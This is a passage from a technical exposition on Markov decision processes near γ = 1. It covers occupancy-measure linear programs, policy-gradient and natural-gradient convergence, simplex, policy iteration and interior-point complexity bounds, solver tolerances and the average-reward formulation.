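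### The same problem in occupancy measures

The leaving example has three occupancy entries, if we treat the absorbing state as having a single action: staying in s1, leaving s1, and being in s2. The two flow constraints leave a single degree of freedom, and the feasible set is the line segment between the points

(1, 0, 0) for never leaving, and (0, 1−γ, γ) for leaving at once.

The objective is the sum of the first two entries, so it is linear. Its slope is constant along the segment, and a linear program solver only has to compare the two endpoints.

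All the distortion comes from the map from p to η. At γ = 0.9999, policies with p between 0.5 and 1 occupy only 0.01% of the segment, next to its low-reward end, while policies with p below 0.0001 occupy half of it. A method that moves p at a constant rate therefore keeps R near zero for almost the whole range of p, and nearly all the improvement comes when p is close to zero.

### How slope and curvature scale in general

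The slope of R with respect to the policy can never be much worse than in the leaving example. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and two policies π and π′ differ in every state by at most δ in total variation, meaning that no set of actions changes its probability by more than δ. The performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues use throughout, gives

R(π) − R(π′) = Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ (π(a|s) − π′(a|s)) Q′(s,a),

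where ρ belongs to π and Q′ to π′. Since Q′ lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the difference is at most δ/(1−γ). The Lipschitz constant of R, the largest ratio of a change in reward to a change in policy, is thus at most 1/(1−γ), and the leaving example comes within a factor γ of it. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space*, credit this scaling to a 2015 paper by Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta, and connect it with the ill-conditioning and the oscillations that appear as γ approaches 1.

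Step sizes depend on curvature, which can grow rapidly as γ nears one. For softmax policies and rewards between 0 and 1, Agarwal and colleagues bound the curvature of the raw discounted reward by 8γ/(1−γ)³, and their convergence proof requires a step size of at most (1−γ)³/8. R includes a factor of 1−γ, so its curvature bound is 8γ/(1−γ)². Step sizes based on these bounds can be far too small for a particular problem. In the leaving example, the curvature of R in the log-odds θ stays below 0.1 at every γ, and only the curvature in p grows like 1/(1−γ)².

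Bounds on the number of steps inherit these powers. For gradient ascent directly on the action probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove that some iterate is within ε of the best raw reward after

64 γ |S||A| D² / ((1−γ)⁶ ε²) steps.

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the largest ratio, over all states, of the time an optimal policy spends in a state to the probability of starting there. If we measure the error in R, the sixth power becomes a fourth power. The bound still grows by a factor of 10¹² as γ goes from 0.9 to 0.9999. This is an upper limit, so an actual run may need far fewer steps.

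A more recent analysis, in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), still has constants of order (1−γ)⁻² and (1−γ)⁻³. It shows that the error falls to ε, plus a residual bias term, in a number of steps of order ε⁻²·⁵. The bias term also contains a factor of 1/(1−γ).

### Vanishing gradients when rewards are sparse

Lowering γ makes the slopes gentler, but it is not an option for tasks with long horizons and sparse rewards, as *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) points out. Sparse rewards also produce flat regions, but for a different reason.

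Agarwal and colleagues study a chain of H + 2 states with four actions. The agent starts at one end, the only reward is at the other, and one action leads towards it. The discount factor is H/(H+1), so the effective horizon is about as long as the chain. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient of the raw reward is at most 3^(−H/4) in size, which is below 10⁻¹¹⁹ for H = 1,000 (γ ≈ 0.999). Many of the higher derivatives obey the same bound. Yet the policy's raw reward is about (H+1)/8 below the optimum, or one eighth in terms of R.

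An optimiser that stops when the gradient is small would stop there immediately. Methods that use curvature to escape flat points do not help, because the curvature vanishes too.

This happens because the agent almost never reaches the reward, so ρ is tiny in the states that matter. Müller and Montúfar count this as a reason for wanting γ close to 1. Raising γ helps only when the effective horizon is as long as the time the current policy takes to reach the reward by chance, which in the chain grows exponentially with H. A better remedy is to start the process in every state with positive probability, which keeps D finite. The result is also specific to gradient methods. Agarwal and colleagues point out that exploration algorithms learn the same chain from a polynomial number of samples, and its linear program is an ordinary one with H + 2 flow constraints.

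### Softmax gradient ascent can take exponential time

Softmax gradient ascent can be extremely slow even when every state has a positive starting probability. Agarwal and colleagues proved that it converges to the optimum under this condition, but gave no rate. In 2020 Mei and colleagues proved that the error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. That constant depends on the smallest probability that the policy gives the best action during the run, and they gave no bound on how small that probability could become.

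Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a problem in which it becomes tiny. Their theorem assumes exact gradients, a uniform starting distribution, a uniform initial policy, rewards between −1 and 1 and a step size h below (1−γ)²/5. For every γ above 0.96 and every sufficiently large number of states, there is an MDP with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

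(c₁/h) · |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))) steps

to bring the raw reward, averaged over all states, within 0.07 of the best. The numbers c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The effective horizon sits in an exponent of an exponent.

The construction is a chain of states whose length is proportional to the effective horizon. In each state, one action ends the process for a reward of about 0.5. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads back along the chain, and its value is close to 1 once the agent behaves well in the earlier states. Until then it appears to be the worst action, so gradient ascent keeps lowering its probability. By the time the earlier states have improved, the probability is so small that the gradient, which is proportional to it, takes very long to raise it again. Li and colleagues show that each state takes at least about the 1.5th power of the time needed by the state two places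 earlier. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 steps, the states two, four and six places later take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

The theorem describes a worst case and requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1−γ)⁻⁶, a factor that is already 10¹² at γ = 0.99. Li and colleagues do not give the constants, so the theorem does not give a step count for any particular model. It does rule out a general guarantee that is polynomial in the effective horizon for plain softmax gradient ascent with step sizes in that range.

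Newer results avoid this bound by changing the algorithm or the setting. *Structure Matters* (2024) combines the gradient with dynamic programming. Its method trains the policy one decision at a time, with later decisions following policies it has already trained, so poor later decisions do not interfere with training earlier ones. The number of gradient steps then grows at most polynomially in 1/(1−γ), and the method avoids the slowdown in Li's construction. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves that gradient ascent on the action probabilities and the natural policy gradient both converge at γ = 1 when the policy has one parameter per state-action pair.

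### Natural gradients: changing the metric

The most important reply to all these results is to measure the length of a step differently. The vanilla update takes the direction in which R rises fastest per unit of change in θ, but a unit of θ may change the behaviour a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. A natural gradient method measures the change in behaviour instead. Its update is

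θ ← θ + h G(θ)⁺ ∇R(θ),

where the matrix G(θ) records how strongly each parameter changes the policy or its occupancy measure, and G⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists.

Sham Kakade proposed the best-known version in 2001. It compares the old and new action probabilities in each state, and weights the states by ρ(s). For softmax policies the update has a simple form, which Agarwal and colleagues derive. In terms of R it is

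π(a|s) ← π(a|s) · exp(h A(s,a)) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The factor ρ(s) in the gradient has cancelled against the ρ(s) in G, and the factor π(a|s) has gone as well. In the sparse chain, the states next to the reward now improve at once, although the agent almost never visits them. This requires exact advantages. A learner that estimates them from its own experience has no data from those states, so for a learner the exploration problem remains.

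Agarwal and colleagues prove that this method comes within ε of the best raw reward in at most 2/((1−γ)²ε) steps, regardless of the number of states and actions. In terms of R, the bound is 2/((1−γ)ε), which grows only in proportion to the effective horizon.

The multiplicative update is a form of mirror descent. Each step maximises the expected advantage minus a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The widely used reinforcement learning algorithms TRPO and PPO build on the same idea. Milosevic and Scherf show that, to first order, updates of this type perform mirror descent on the occupancy polytope by changing the policy.

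The step size can also grow. As the step size h tends to infinity, the multiplicative update puts all the probability on the action with the largest advantage. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a schedule of increasing step sizes that depends only on the horizon, so it needs no problem-specific tuning. The analysis covers only exact updates.

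Experiments in *Continuous-Time Policy Gradient from Discrete Data* (2026) show a similar benefit when the scale of the dynamics changes rather than the discount factor. With larger control or noise coefficients, vanilla policy gradient with a fixed step size became much less stable, while the natural gradient, TRPO and PPO were more robust.

### Natural gradients in occupancy space

Kakade's metric compares policies. A group led by Tetsuro Morimura proposed comparing occupancy measures instead, using the Fisher metric, which gives a small change v in η the squared length Σ v(s,a)²/η(s,a). *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (Müller and Montúfar, 2022) expresses both metrics in occupancy space. Morimura's metric is the curvature of the negative entropy of η, and Kakade's is the curvature of the negative conditional entropy. Conditional entropy measures how random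 the actions are once the state is known. Kakade's metric equals Morimura's minus a term for the change in the state occupancy ρ.

This view is useful because R is linear in η. If the policy has one softmax parameter per state-action pair and every policy visits every state, η moves exactly along the path of steepest ascent in the polytope under the chosen metric, whatever the parametrisation. This holds in the limit of small steps, called gradient flow.

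For the leaving example we can write down these flows. Let g = (R − (1−γ))(1 − R), which is zero at both ends of the segment. Then the speed dR/dt is

- g²/γ² for vanilla softmax gradient ascent,
- g for the natural gradient with Morimura's metric,
- g · R/(1−γ) for the natural gradient with Kakade's metric.

At p = 0.5 and γ = 0.9999, g is about 0.0001, so the vanilla method has a speed of 10⁻⁸ and Morimura's has a speed of 10⁻⁴. The table gives the time each needs to go from p = 0.5 to R = 0.5, where time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. The rows therefore have different units, and the useful comparison is along each row.

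| Method | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla softmax gradient | 15 | 110 | 1,015 | 10,019 |
| Natural gradient, Morimura's metric | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| Natural gradient, Kakade's metric | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In this example, the time vanilla policy gradient takes grows in proportion to the effective horizon. With Morimura's natural gradient it grows with the logarithm of the horizon, and with Kakade's it hardly changes, so natural gradients remove the slowdown almost completely.

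### The gradient flow of a linear program

Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), in *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*, study the flow under Morimura's metric for linear programs in general. Their starting point is an older result that ties it to regularisation. If the flow starts at η₀, then at time t it is at the point that maximises

⟨r, η⟩ − (1/t) · KL(η, η₀)

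over the polytope. Following the flow for a time t is therefore the same as solving the linear program with a KL penalty of strength 1/t.

The penalised objective is at least as high at the point reached at time t as at the optimum η*, so the reward at that point is within KL(η*, η₀)/t of the best. In the leaving example, started from p = 0.5, this divergence is 2.4 at γ = 0.9 and 9.2 at γ = 0.9999, which explains the logarithmic growth in the table.

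Close to the optimum the convergence becomes exponential. When the optimum is unique, Müller and colleagues prove that the error eventually shrinks roughly like exp(−Δt), where Δ is the smallest value of

(R* − R(π)) / TV(η*, η_π)

over the deterministic policies π that differ from the optimal one in a single state. Here R* is the best reward, and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. Δ is the gentlest slope along any edge of the polytope that leaves the optimal vertex. In the leaving example there is one edge, its ends have no positive entries in common, and Δ = γ. The rate hardly changes as γ approaches 1. In other problems Δ can be small, for instance when a second policy is almost as good as the best one.

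They tested the theory on a two-state problem with γ = 0.9, using 30 random starting points and a step size of 0.01. With Δ = 0.8, Kakade's and Morimura's natural gradient methods both converged at the predicted rate. Changing one reward lowered Δ to about 0.58. The known guaranteed rate for Kakade's method was then 1.1, and both methods converged at this faster rate. The bound for Morimura's metric is therefore correct but sometimes pessimistic.

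If several policies are optimal, the flow converges to the optimal η with the smallest KL divergence from its starting point, so the limit depends on the starting policy.

Müller and Montúfar show that under the Euclidean metric on η, the flow reaches the boundary of the polytope in finite time and the softmax parameters diverge. The Fisher metric prevents this because its lengths grow without limit near the boundary. A stronger barrier, built from logarithms of the entries of η, gives the path that interior-point solvers for linear programs follow.

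### Entropy regularisation

Many practitioners add a bonus for randomness to the reward. It keeps action probabilities away from zero, so a good action cannot fade out as it does in Li's construction. Agarwal and colleagues use a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. With it, softmax gradient ascent needs at most

320 |S|²|A|² D² / ((1−γ)⁶ ε²) steps.

This is polynomial where the plain method can be doubly exponential, although at γ = 0.9999 the factor (1−γ)⁻⁶ alone is 10²⁴.

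A bonus also changes the problem and usually the best policy. Agarwal and colleagues choose a penalty strength proportional to ε(1−γ), so a planner who wants an accurate answer near γ = 1 can use only a weak penalty. An entropy bonus on η causes only mild distortion. By the link between flow and penalty, the error from a bonus of strength λ shrinks roughly like exp(−Δ/λ) once λ is small enough. Regularisation also works well with natural gradients. Müller and Montúfar show that when the same function defines the bonus and the metric, a suitable step size turns the method into an approximate Newton method, which converges quadratically near the optimum.

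### What each step costs

A vanilla policy gradient step requires V and ρ for the current policy, so the planner solves two linear systems with one equation per state. With a dense transition matrix, this takes on the order of |S|³ operations. As γ rises, the solutions also become more sensitive to rounding errors, which can grow by a factor of up to about 2/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9999, the solutions can lose about four of the sixteen digits available in standard double-precision arithmetic.

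Kakade's update for softmax policies needs little extra computation, because the formula contains only the advantages and the planner never builds G. With a general parametrisation, the planner needs G⁺∇R. For 80 parameters, inverting G directly takes on the order of 80³ (about 500,000) operations, compared with 8,000 for solving a linear system with 20 states.

Müller and colleagues show that Morimura's natural gradient can be found by a least-squares fit, without an explicit inverse. It is the vector w for which w·∇log η(s,a) best fits the reward r(s,a), on average over η. A learner can estimate this fit from samples, but it needs the derivative of log η, and hence of log ρ. To compute this derivative, a planner must solve one more linear system in the states for every parameter, although all these systems share the same matrix. Kakade's version instead fits the advantages with ∇log π,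 which is available directly from the policy. Müller and Montúfar therefore describe better metrics as a solution in principle that can require a lot of computation.

Because the objective is linear, k exact mirror descent steps of size h in occupancy space end at the same point as a single step of size kh. A planner with a known model can therefore skip the intermediate steps by solving the penalised linear program once with a very large step size, which amounts to solving the linear program itself.

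The guarantees for natural gradients assume that the policy can choose its action probabilities separately in every state. Müller and Montúfar note that these guarantees do not apply to agents that see only partial observations, because such an agent has to use the same action probabilities in states that look alike to it.

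## Solving the linear program when the discount factor is close to one

On problems larger than the leaving example, linear program solvers do more work as γ approaches 1. The worst-case bound on this work grows with the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) for some algorithms and only with the logarithm of the horizon for others. One algorithm, introduced in November 2026, has a bound that does not depend on γ. Below, n is the number of states and m is the number of state-action pairs, so a model with 20 states and 4 actions in each has n = 20 and m = 80.

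### Simplex pivots and policy iteration

The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in 1947, moves from vertex to vertex along the edges of the feasible set in steps called pivots, never lowering the objective. At every vertex, it computes a dual value for each row and uses these values to calculate how fast the objective changes as an unused entry grows from zero.

In an MDP, a vertex is a deterministic policy, the dual values are that policy's V(s), and the rate for a pair (s,a) is its advantage A(s,a). If any pair has a positive advantage, the method brings one such pair into the solution and removes another. If every state has positive starting probability, the removed pair is the same state with its current action, so each pivot changes the policy in exactly one state.

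Howard's policy iteration (1960) makes many such changes at once. It computes V for the current policy and then switches every state to its action with the largest advantage. Together these switches cannot lower R, because by the performance difference lemma R changes by the sum of ρ′(s) A(s,π′(s)) over states, where ρ′ is the occupancy measure of the new policy π′, and no term is negative.

In the alternation example with γ = 0.9, the policy that never changes state has values V = (0, 0), and both unused pairs have advantage 1. Starting from this policy, a simplex pivot in s1 gives the policy that always plays a1, with V = (1, 0). The advantage of (s2,a2) is now 1.9, and a second pivot gives alternation. Howard's method makes both switches in one iteration. Both methods then compute V = (10, 10) and stop because no advantage is positive. Each method takes the same number of steps for every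 positive γ below 1.

Value iteration is simpler and doesn't require solving linear systems. It starts from any V and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the right-hand side of Bellman's equation. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least 1/γ. In the alternation example, starting from V = 0, getting within one part in a million of V* takes 132 sweeps at γ = 0.9 and 138,149 at γ = 0.9999. Yet V = 0 already gives the right action in both states. The sweeps only raise the two values together from 0 towards 1/(1−γ), and adding the same amount to every state's value doesn't change which action is best.

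### Where the factor 1/(1−γ) comes from

In 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule, which picks the largest advantage, and Howard's method both have iteration bounds that depend only on n, m and γ, not on the sizes of the rewards or the number of digits in the transition probabilities. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick then removed a factor of n from the bound for Howard's method and extended the result to two-player games, and Bruno Scherrer tightened the bound's logarithmic factor in 2013.

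The proof for Howard's method uses the Bellman slack δ*(s,a) under V*. For any policy π, the gap V*(s) − V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of the slacks of the actions π takes from s onwards. The gap is at least the slack of the first action, and at most 1/(1−γ) times the largest slack of any action π uses.

Suppose Howard's method starts from a non-optimal policy whose largest slack is D, in state s. The policy's gap is then at most D/(1−γ) in every state. Each iteration closes the gap at least as fast as a sweep of value iteration, so after k iterations the gap is at most γᵏD/(1−γ), which is below D once γᵏ < 1−γ. Any policy that uses the original action in s has a gap of at least D there, so from then on the method never uses that action in s.

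Ruling out one action takes 22 iterations at γ = 0.9 and about 92,100 at γ = 0.9999. The same argument then applies to the current policy and rules out another action. At most m − n actions can be ruled out, which gives a limit of about 5.5 million iterations for the model with 20 states and 4 actions per state at γ = 0.9999.

In practice, Howard's method takes far fewer iterations than this, usually a few dozen at most and often fewer than ten. Still, the dependence on γ is not just a weakness of the proof, because no bound for Howard's method can be polynomial in n and m alone. John Fearnley showed in 2010 that the method can take a number of iterations exponential in the number of states when the objective is total or average reward. Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers extended this to discounted rewards in 2012, with γ extremely close to 1.

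### Interior-point methods

An interior-point method starts inside the polytope, where every entry of η is positive. It follows the curve of points that maximise

⟨r, η⟩ + λ Σ log η(s,a)

while it lowers λ towards zero. The logarithms keep the entries positive along the way, and each step requires the solution of a linear system with one equation per state.

The leaving example shows why γ has little effect on this method. Points on its feasible segment have the form (1−c, (1−γ)c, γc), where c runs from 0 (never leaving) to 1 (leaving at once). Taking logarithms turns the factors 1−γ and γ into additive constants, so γ affects the maximiser only through the reward 1−γc. At λ = 0.01 the curve passes through R ≈ 0.980 both at γ = 0.9 and at γ = 0.9999. The probability of leaving at those two points is about 0.002 and 0.000002 respectively, and the method reaches the second as easily as the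 first.

Some dependence on γ remains because the solver must identify which entries are zero at the optimum. With a uniform starting distribution, a positive entry at a vertex can be as small as (1−γ)/n. The solver must lower λ until the vanishing entries are clearly below that level, which takes a number of steps that grows with log(n/(1−γ)). Ye's 2005 interior-point method, the first algorithm for discounted MDPs with a bound of this kind, identifies an action that cannot be optimal, discards it and continues with the smaller problem.

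### The bounds side by side

*Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) collects the earlier bounds for exact solutions and adds new ones. In the table, L is log(1/(1−γ)), and ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^ω operations. The table omits constants, and its last three rows also omit powers of log m.

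| Method | Bound on running time | Growth of the γ factor from 0.9 to 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex, Dantzig's rule | (n^(ω+1) m + n² m²) L/(1−γ) | 4,000 times |
| Howard's policy iteration | (n^ω m + n m²) L/(1−γ) | 4,000 times |
| Ye's interior-point method | m⁴ log(n/(1−γ)) | 2.3 times for n = 20 |
| Graur and colleagues, value iteration inside | n^ω m + n m² L/(1−γ) | 4,000 times |
| Graur and colleagues, interior point inside | m^(ω+1) L | 4 times |
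| Graur and colleagues, randomised, interior point inside | (n² m + n^3.5) L | 4 times |
| Graur and colleagues, randomised, sampled value iteration inside | n^(ω+1) + (n² m + n^1.5 m/(1−γ)) × a power of L | over 1,000 times |

For 20 states and 4 actions, with cubic-time matrix multiplication, the bounds for Howard's method and Ye's method cross near γ = 0.99. Howard's bound is smaller below that value and about 140 times larger than Ye's at γ = 0.9999, though it greatly overestimates the actual running time.

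The new algorithms of Graur and colleagues follow the elimination proof above. They start from an arbitrary policy and run any approximate solver with a relative accuracy of order 1−γ. That run, plus the exact evaluation of a few policies, is enough to identify one action of the starting policy that no optimal policy uses. The algorithms discard this action and repeat, at most about m times. A randomised version draws the starting policy uniformly at random in each round. This discards more actions per round on average, so about n rounds suffice, which helps when there are many actions per state.

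An approximate solver cannot guarantee on its own that the policy it returns is optimal. Two actions can differ in value by an arbitrarily small amount, and no known accuracy that depends only on the problem's dimensions and γ is sufficient.

The exponent ω has fallen since these bounds appeared. Graur and colleagues used ω ≈ 2.371. According to a theory blog post, Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October 2026 and then proved that no arithmetic circuit can do better. This shrinks the terms in n^ω. The interior-point term improves less because its solver also has a term of about m^2.34, which depends on a different matrix multiplication constant. Software is unaffected because it multiplies matrices in roughly cubic time.

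### Deterministic transitions are a special case

In *The Simplex Method Is Strongly Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Ian Post and Yinyu Ye proved that the simplex method with Dantzig's rule needs at most on the order of n³m² log² n pivots, whatever the discount factor. The proof covers only models in which each action leads to one certain next state, but some later work cites it as a result about MDPs in general. The abbreviation "DMDP" may have added to the confusion, since, as Graur and colleagues point out, authors use it for both discounted and deterministic MDPs.

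The proof depends on this restriction. Under a deterministic policy in a deterministic model, every state lies either on a cycle or on a path leading into one. If one unit of flow starts in each state and occupancy is the total of discounted visits, without normalisation, a state on a path has an occupancy between 1 and n, and a state on a cycle has one between 1/(n(1−γ)) and n/(1−γ). Within each range, the largest and smallest values differ by a factor of at most n², which does not depend on γ. If transitions are random, a state that the agent leaves with probability 0.001 per step can have an occupancy between the two ranges, and the argument fails.

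The linear program is also sparse when transitions are deterministic. Each column of the flow constraints has a 1 in the row of the current state and −γ in the row of the next, so at most two entries are non-zero. *A strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs with at most two nonzero* (2024) solves every program of this shape in a number of operations that does not depend on the values of its coefficients. It treats the program as a minimum-cost flow through a network whose edges can lose part of their flow, as happens under discounting. A cost limit or a random transition can give a column a third non-zero entry, which takes the program out of this class.

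### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that solves any linear program in strongly polynomial time. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, reports that the algorithm uses no randomness and that key claims have proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The result settles the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems in mathematics, which Graur and colleagues had described as an outstanding open problem only months earlier.

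Until then, every polynomial method for general linear programs could need more operations when the data had more digits. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in the ellipsoid method, the first polynomial algorithm for linear programming, longer numbers slow down each operation and also increase the number of operations the method may take.

Ye's bounds for MDPs do not depend on the digits of the rewards or transition probabilities, but they do depend on γ. If γ = 1 − 10⁻ᵏ, the factor log(1/(1−γ)) is proportional to k, the number of nines in γ. Ye's methods are therefore strongly polynomial only if γ is fixed in advance. Earlier results for well-conditioned linear programs did not help because, as Graur and colleagues explain, the relevant condition numbers for an MDP's flow constraints depend on the digits of the transition probabilities.

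The occupancy program has n rows and m columns, so the new algorithm gives a bound that depends only on n and m for every MDP, including those with random transitions, and for any γ. It also covers the program with cost limits and the average-reward program, which the discounted results above do not.

*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists another related advance, a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. These games are MDPs in which two opponents control different states. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had a polynomial bound for them only when the discount factor was constant.

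In practice the gain is small. At γ = 0.9999, the factor that disappears is log(10,000), about 9, and a higher power of m in a general algorithm's running time can easily outweigh that. A bound on the number of exact operations also doesn't account for rounding error, which is the more pressing problem when γ is close to 1.

### Why the Hirsch result does not affect MDPs

On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. In 1957 Warren Hirsch had asked whether any two vertices of a polytope are joined by a path of at most f − d edges, where f is the number of facets (flat sides) and d the dimension. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the bound by only about 5%, and a bound polynomial in f and d remained possible. The new polytopes rule out any such bound because some of their vertices are joined only by longer paths. A simplex method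 that visits only exact vertices must follow such a path, so Huiberts concludes that no version of it can run in polynomial time on all linear programs.

Occupancy polytopes do not have this problem. Any two deterministic policies differ in at most n states, and changing the action in one state at a time either moves η along an edge or leaves it unchanged, so any two vertices are at most n edges apart. Hirsch's original bound, the number of facets minus the dimension, also holds. If every state has at least two actions and a positive starting probability, the polytope has m facets and dimension m − n, so the bound is n. With 20 states and 4 actions per state, the polytope has about 1.1 trillion vertices, and any two are at most 20 edges apart.

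There is always a short path to an optimal policy that improves at every step. Let π be a policy that is not optimal and π* an optimal one. By the performance difference lemma, R(π*) − R(π) is the sum over states of ρ*(s) A(s,π*(s)), where A is the advantage under π. The sum is positive, so at least one term is positive. The two policies must differ in that term's state, because the advantage is zero wherever they agree. Switching π to the action of π* in that state raises R and leaves one fewer difference, so the policy is optimal after at most n such switches.

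A pivot rule has to work without π*, so it may take a much longer route. Mary Melekopoglou and Anne Condon showed in 1994 that several natural rules for changing one state at a time can take exponentially many steps on MDPs. Unlike the new polytopes, those of MDPs do have a short path, and the difficulty is finding it.

Cost limits remove this protection. With a single state and d + 1 actions, the flow constraint only requires η to sum to one, so enough cost limits can produce any d-dimensional polytope. Some of the counterexamples have 2d facets, as Kalai notes, so 2d limits would be enough to reproduce one. The case is purely theoretical, because the smallest counterexample, according to Huiberts, has dimension 10^(10^19). She also points out that practical simplex codes perturb the bounds or costs slightly, and that her group had already proved that a simplex method with perturbed bounds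 runs in polynomial time.

### Tolerances near γ = 1

A solver stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, often 10⁻⁶ per row by default, which can be too loose when γ is close to 1. The flow constraints sum to (1−γ)(Σ η − 1) = 0, so if their residuals add up to 10⁻⁶, the total mass Σ η is off by 10⁻⁶/(1−γ), which is 1% at γ = 0.9999. If 20 rows each have a residual of 10⁻⁶ with the same sign, the error is 20%. The reported R is then wrong by a similar proportion and can exceed the true optimum. Simplex codes are less affected because they compute each vertex by solving a linear system. Interior-point methods that stop early, and especially first-order methods, often leave residuals not far below the tolerance.

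Adding the row Σ η = 1 fixes the total occupancy but not how it is divided between states. Suppose two states each lead only to themselves and the process starts in each with probability one half. Residuals of 10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶ in the flow constraints cancel in the total, but at γ = 0.9999 they produce occupancies of 0.51 and 0.49. In the alternation example, under the alternating policy, the same residuals shift each occupancy by only about 5 × 10⁻⁷, because mass that starts in the wrong state moves on at the next step. Such errors can be large when the agent can remain in one part of the state space for a time comparable to the effective horizon. For these models it helps to divide the flow constraints by 1−γ, so that the tolerance applies to shares of time.

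The extra row has another benefit, because a planner can exploit the freedom it leaves in the dual values. Let g be the multiplier of the extra row and h(s) the multipliers of the flow constraints. The dual constraints become

g + h(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ α(s′|s,a) h(s′), summed over s′,

and the ordinary values are V(s) = h(s) + g/(1−γ). In the alternation example, V is 10,000 in both states at γ = 0.9999, whereas g = 1 and h = (0, 0) solve the dual at every γ. Pulling out the common level in this way keeps the numbers small and leaves the solver with the differences between states, which determine the policy. It is also the part of V on which value iteration wasted its 138,149 sweeps.

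The duality gap is the difference between the primal and dual objectives. When rewards are sparse, a small absolute gap does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose the agent is next to a goal and can either step in, earning 1 and ending the process, or wait and earn nothing. Stepping in at once is optimal and gives R = 1−γ, since the reward arrives only at step 0. Waiting for ever gives R = 0. At γ = 0.999999 these values differ by 10⁻⁶, so a solver with an absolute gap tolerance of that size may accept a policy that never reaches the goal. Multiplying the rewards by 1/(1−γ), or using a relative gap, avoids this error.

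Whatever the settings, the planner can do a final check with little computation by reading the policy off η, solving one linear system for its V, and looking for positive advantages. If there are any, the planner switches to those actions and repeats the check. This amounts to a few iterations of Howard's method from a very good starting point, and the accuracy of the result then depends on the linear solve rather than the solver's tolerance. With cost limits, the switching step would ignore the limits, so the planner has to include their multipliers in the rewards when checking the slacks, and check the limits using the ρ of the recovered policy.

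### The average-reward program

When the long-run average is the real objective, one can set γ = 1 and avoid the small factor altogether. The starting terms vanish from the flow constraints and the program becomes

maximise Σ₍s,a₎ r(s,a) η(s,a)

subject to Σₐ η(s,a) = Σ₍s′,a′₎ α(s|s′,a′) η(s′,a′) for every state s,

Σ η = 1, and η ≥ 0.

The total-mass constraint, which was optional before, is now necessary because the flow constraints alone would also allow η = 0 and every multiple of a solution. One of the flow constraints is redundant because adding them all gives 0 = 0.

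In the alternation example the constraints reduce to η(s1,a1) = η(s2,a2), and the feasible set is a triangle whose vertices are alternation, staying in s1 for ever and staying in s2 for ever. Alternation earns 1, with dual values g = 1 and h = (0, 0). A fourth deterministic policy never changes state, so its occupancy depends on where the process starts and can be anywhere on the edge between the two staying vertices.

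That policy has two recurrent classes, groups of states that the agent never leaves after entering. The simple program is correct if every policy has a single recurrent class. Otherwise it can be wrong, because it contains no starting distribution. If a state with reward 1 and a state with reward 0 each lead only to themselves, the program puts all the mass on the first and has an optimum of 1, even if the process starts in the second state half the time and the true average is 0.5. The program also doesn't determine which actions to take in states that the agent only passes through, because their long-run share of time is zero.

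Arie Hordijk and Lodewijk Kallenberg solved both problems in 1979 with a second set of variables, y(s,a) ≥ 0, and a second set of constraints:

Σₐ η(s,a) + Σₐ y(s,a) − Σ₍s′,a′₎ α(s|s′,a′) y(s′,a′) = μ(s) for every state s.

The variables y describe how probability mass moves from where it starts to where it settles. Adding up these constraints gives Σ η = 1, so a separate constraint on the total is unnecessary. Suppose a start state s0 has two actions, one leading to a state A with reward 1 at every step and the other to a state B with reward 0 at every step. The new constraints make the two y entries for s0 sum to 1, and make each equal to the long-run share of time spent in the state its action leads to. The optimum is y = 1 on the action leading to A. The policy read off from a solution uses an action with positive η in states that have one, and an action with positive y elsewhere. This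 policy is optimal if the solution is an optimal vertex.

This doubles the number of variables and rows. A discounted program with γ above Blackwell's threshold avoids the doubling, because its μ already ties the mass to the starting states. But the threshold is usually unknown, and it may be close enough to 1 to bring back the tolerance problems.

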